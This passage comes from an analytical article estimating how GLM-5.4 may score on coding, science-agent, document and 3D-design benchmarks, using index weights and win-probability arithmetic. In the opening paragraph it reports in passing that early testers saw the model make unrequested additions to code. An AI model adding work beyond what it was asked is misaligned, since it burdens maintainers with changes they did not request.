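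GLM-5.4 may therefore improve more on some coding tests than on others. It checks its work repeatedly, which should help on Terminal-Bench, where every test must pass and the agent has up to eight hours. FrontierCode could be harder for it, since maintainers may reject unrequested additions like those early testers saw.

**In other agent work**, the measured gap is much wider. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The best model with released weights scored 13%, so GLM-5.3 scored no more than that. The test makes up 15% of the index and accounts for at least seven of the 26 points that separated GLM-5.3 from Opus 5.5 in October. FrontierCode has the same weight and accounts for at least 2.7 of those points.

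The second pass through GLM-5.4's middle layers may help here, since the looped 30-billion-parameter model improved on science questions. Image input should help with office documents, but the effect on the index would be small. GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, has a weight of 5%, and the best score on it is about 33%, so going from zero to the best score would add less than two points.

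GLM-5.4 may already be close to the leaders in visual design, though the evidence is thin. Among earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 ranked second for web development on Code Arena, and Kimi K3 ranked first on the same organization's leaderboard for web interfaces in the week it launched, according to Amplifying. Leiphone's testers preferred GLM-5.4's work to Astra's in all three of their tasks, 李 reported.

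Astra is a strong opponent. It ranks first on AA-3D, 47 points ahead of Fable 5.2, so graders should prefer its scenes to Fable 5.2's about 57% of the time. If GLM-5.4 were 100 points below Astra, it would win 36% of comparisons and three in a row about one time in 21. If the two models were equal, it would win three in a row one time in eight. The result therefore makes a large deficit less likely, but three jobs are too few to show that GLM-5.4 is ahead.

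AA-3D would test GLM-5.4's design work better than these jobs or the pelicans Willison had it draw without tools, because models work as agents in AA-3D and the graders compare many scenes.
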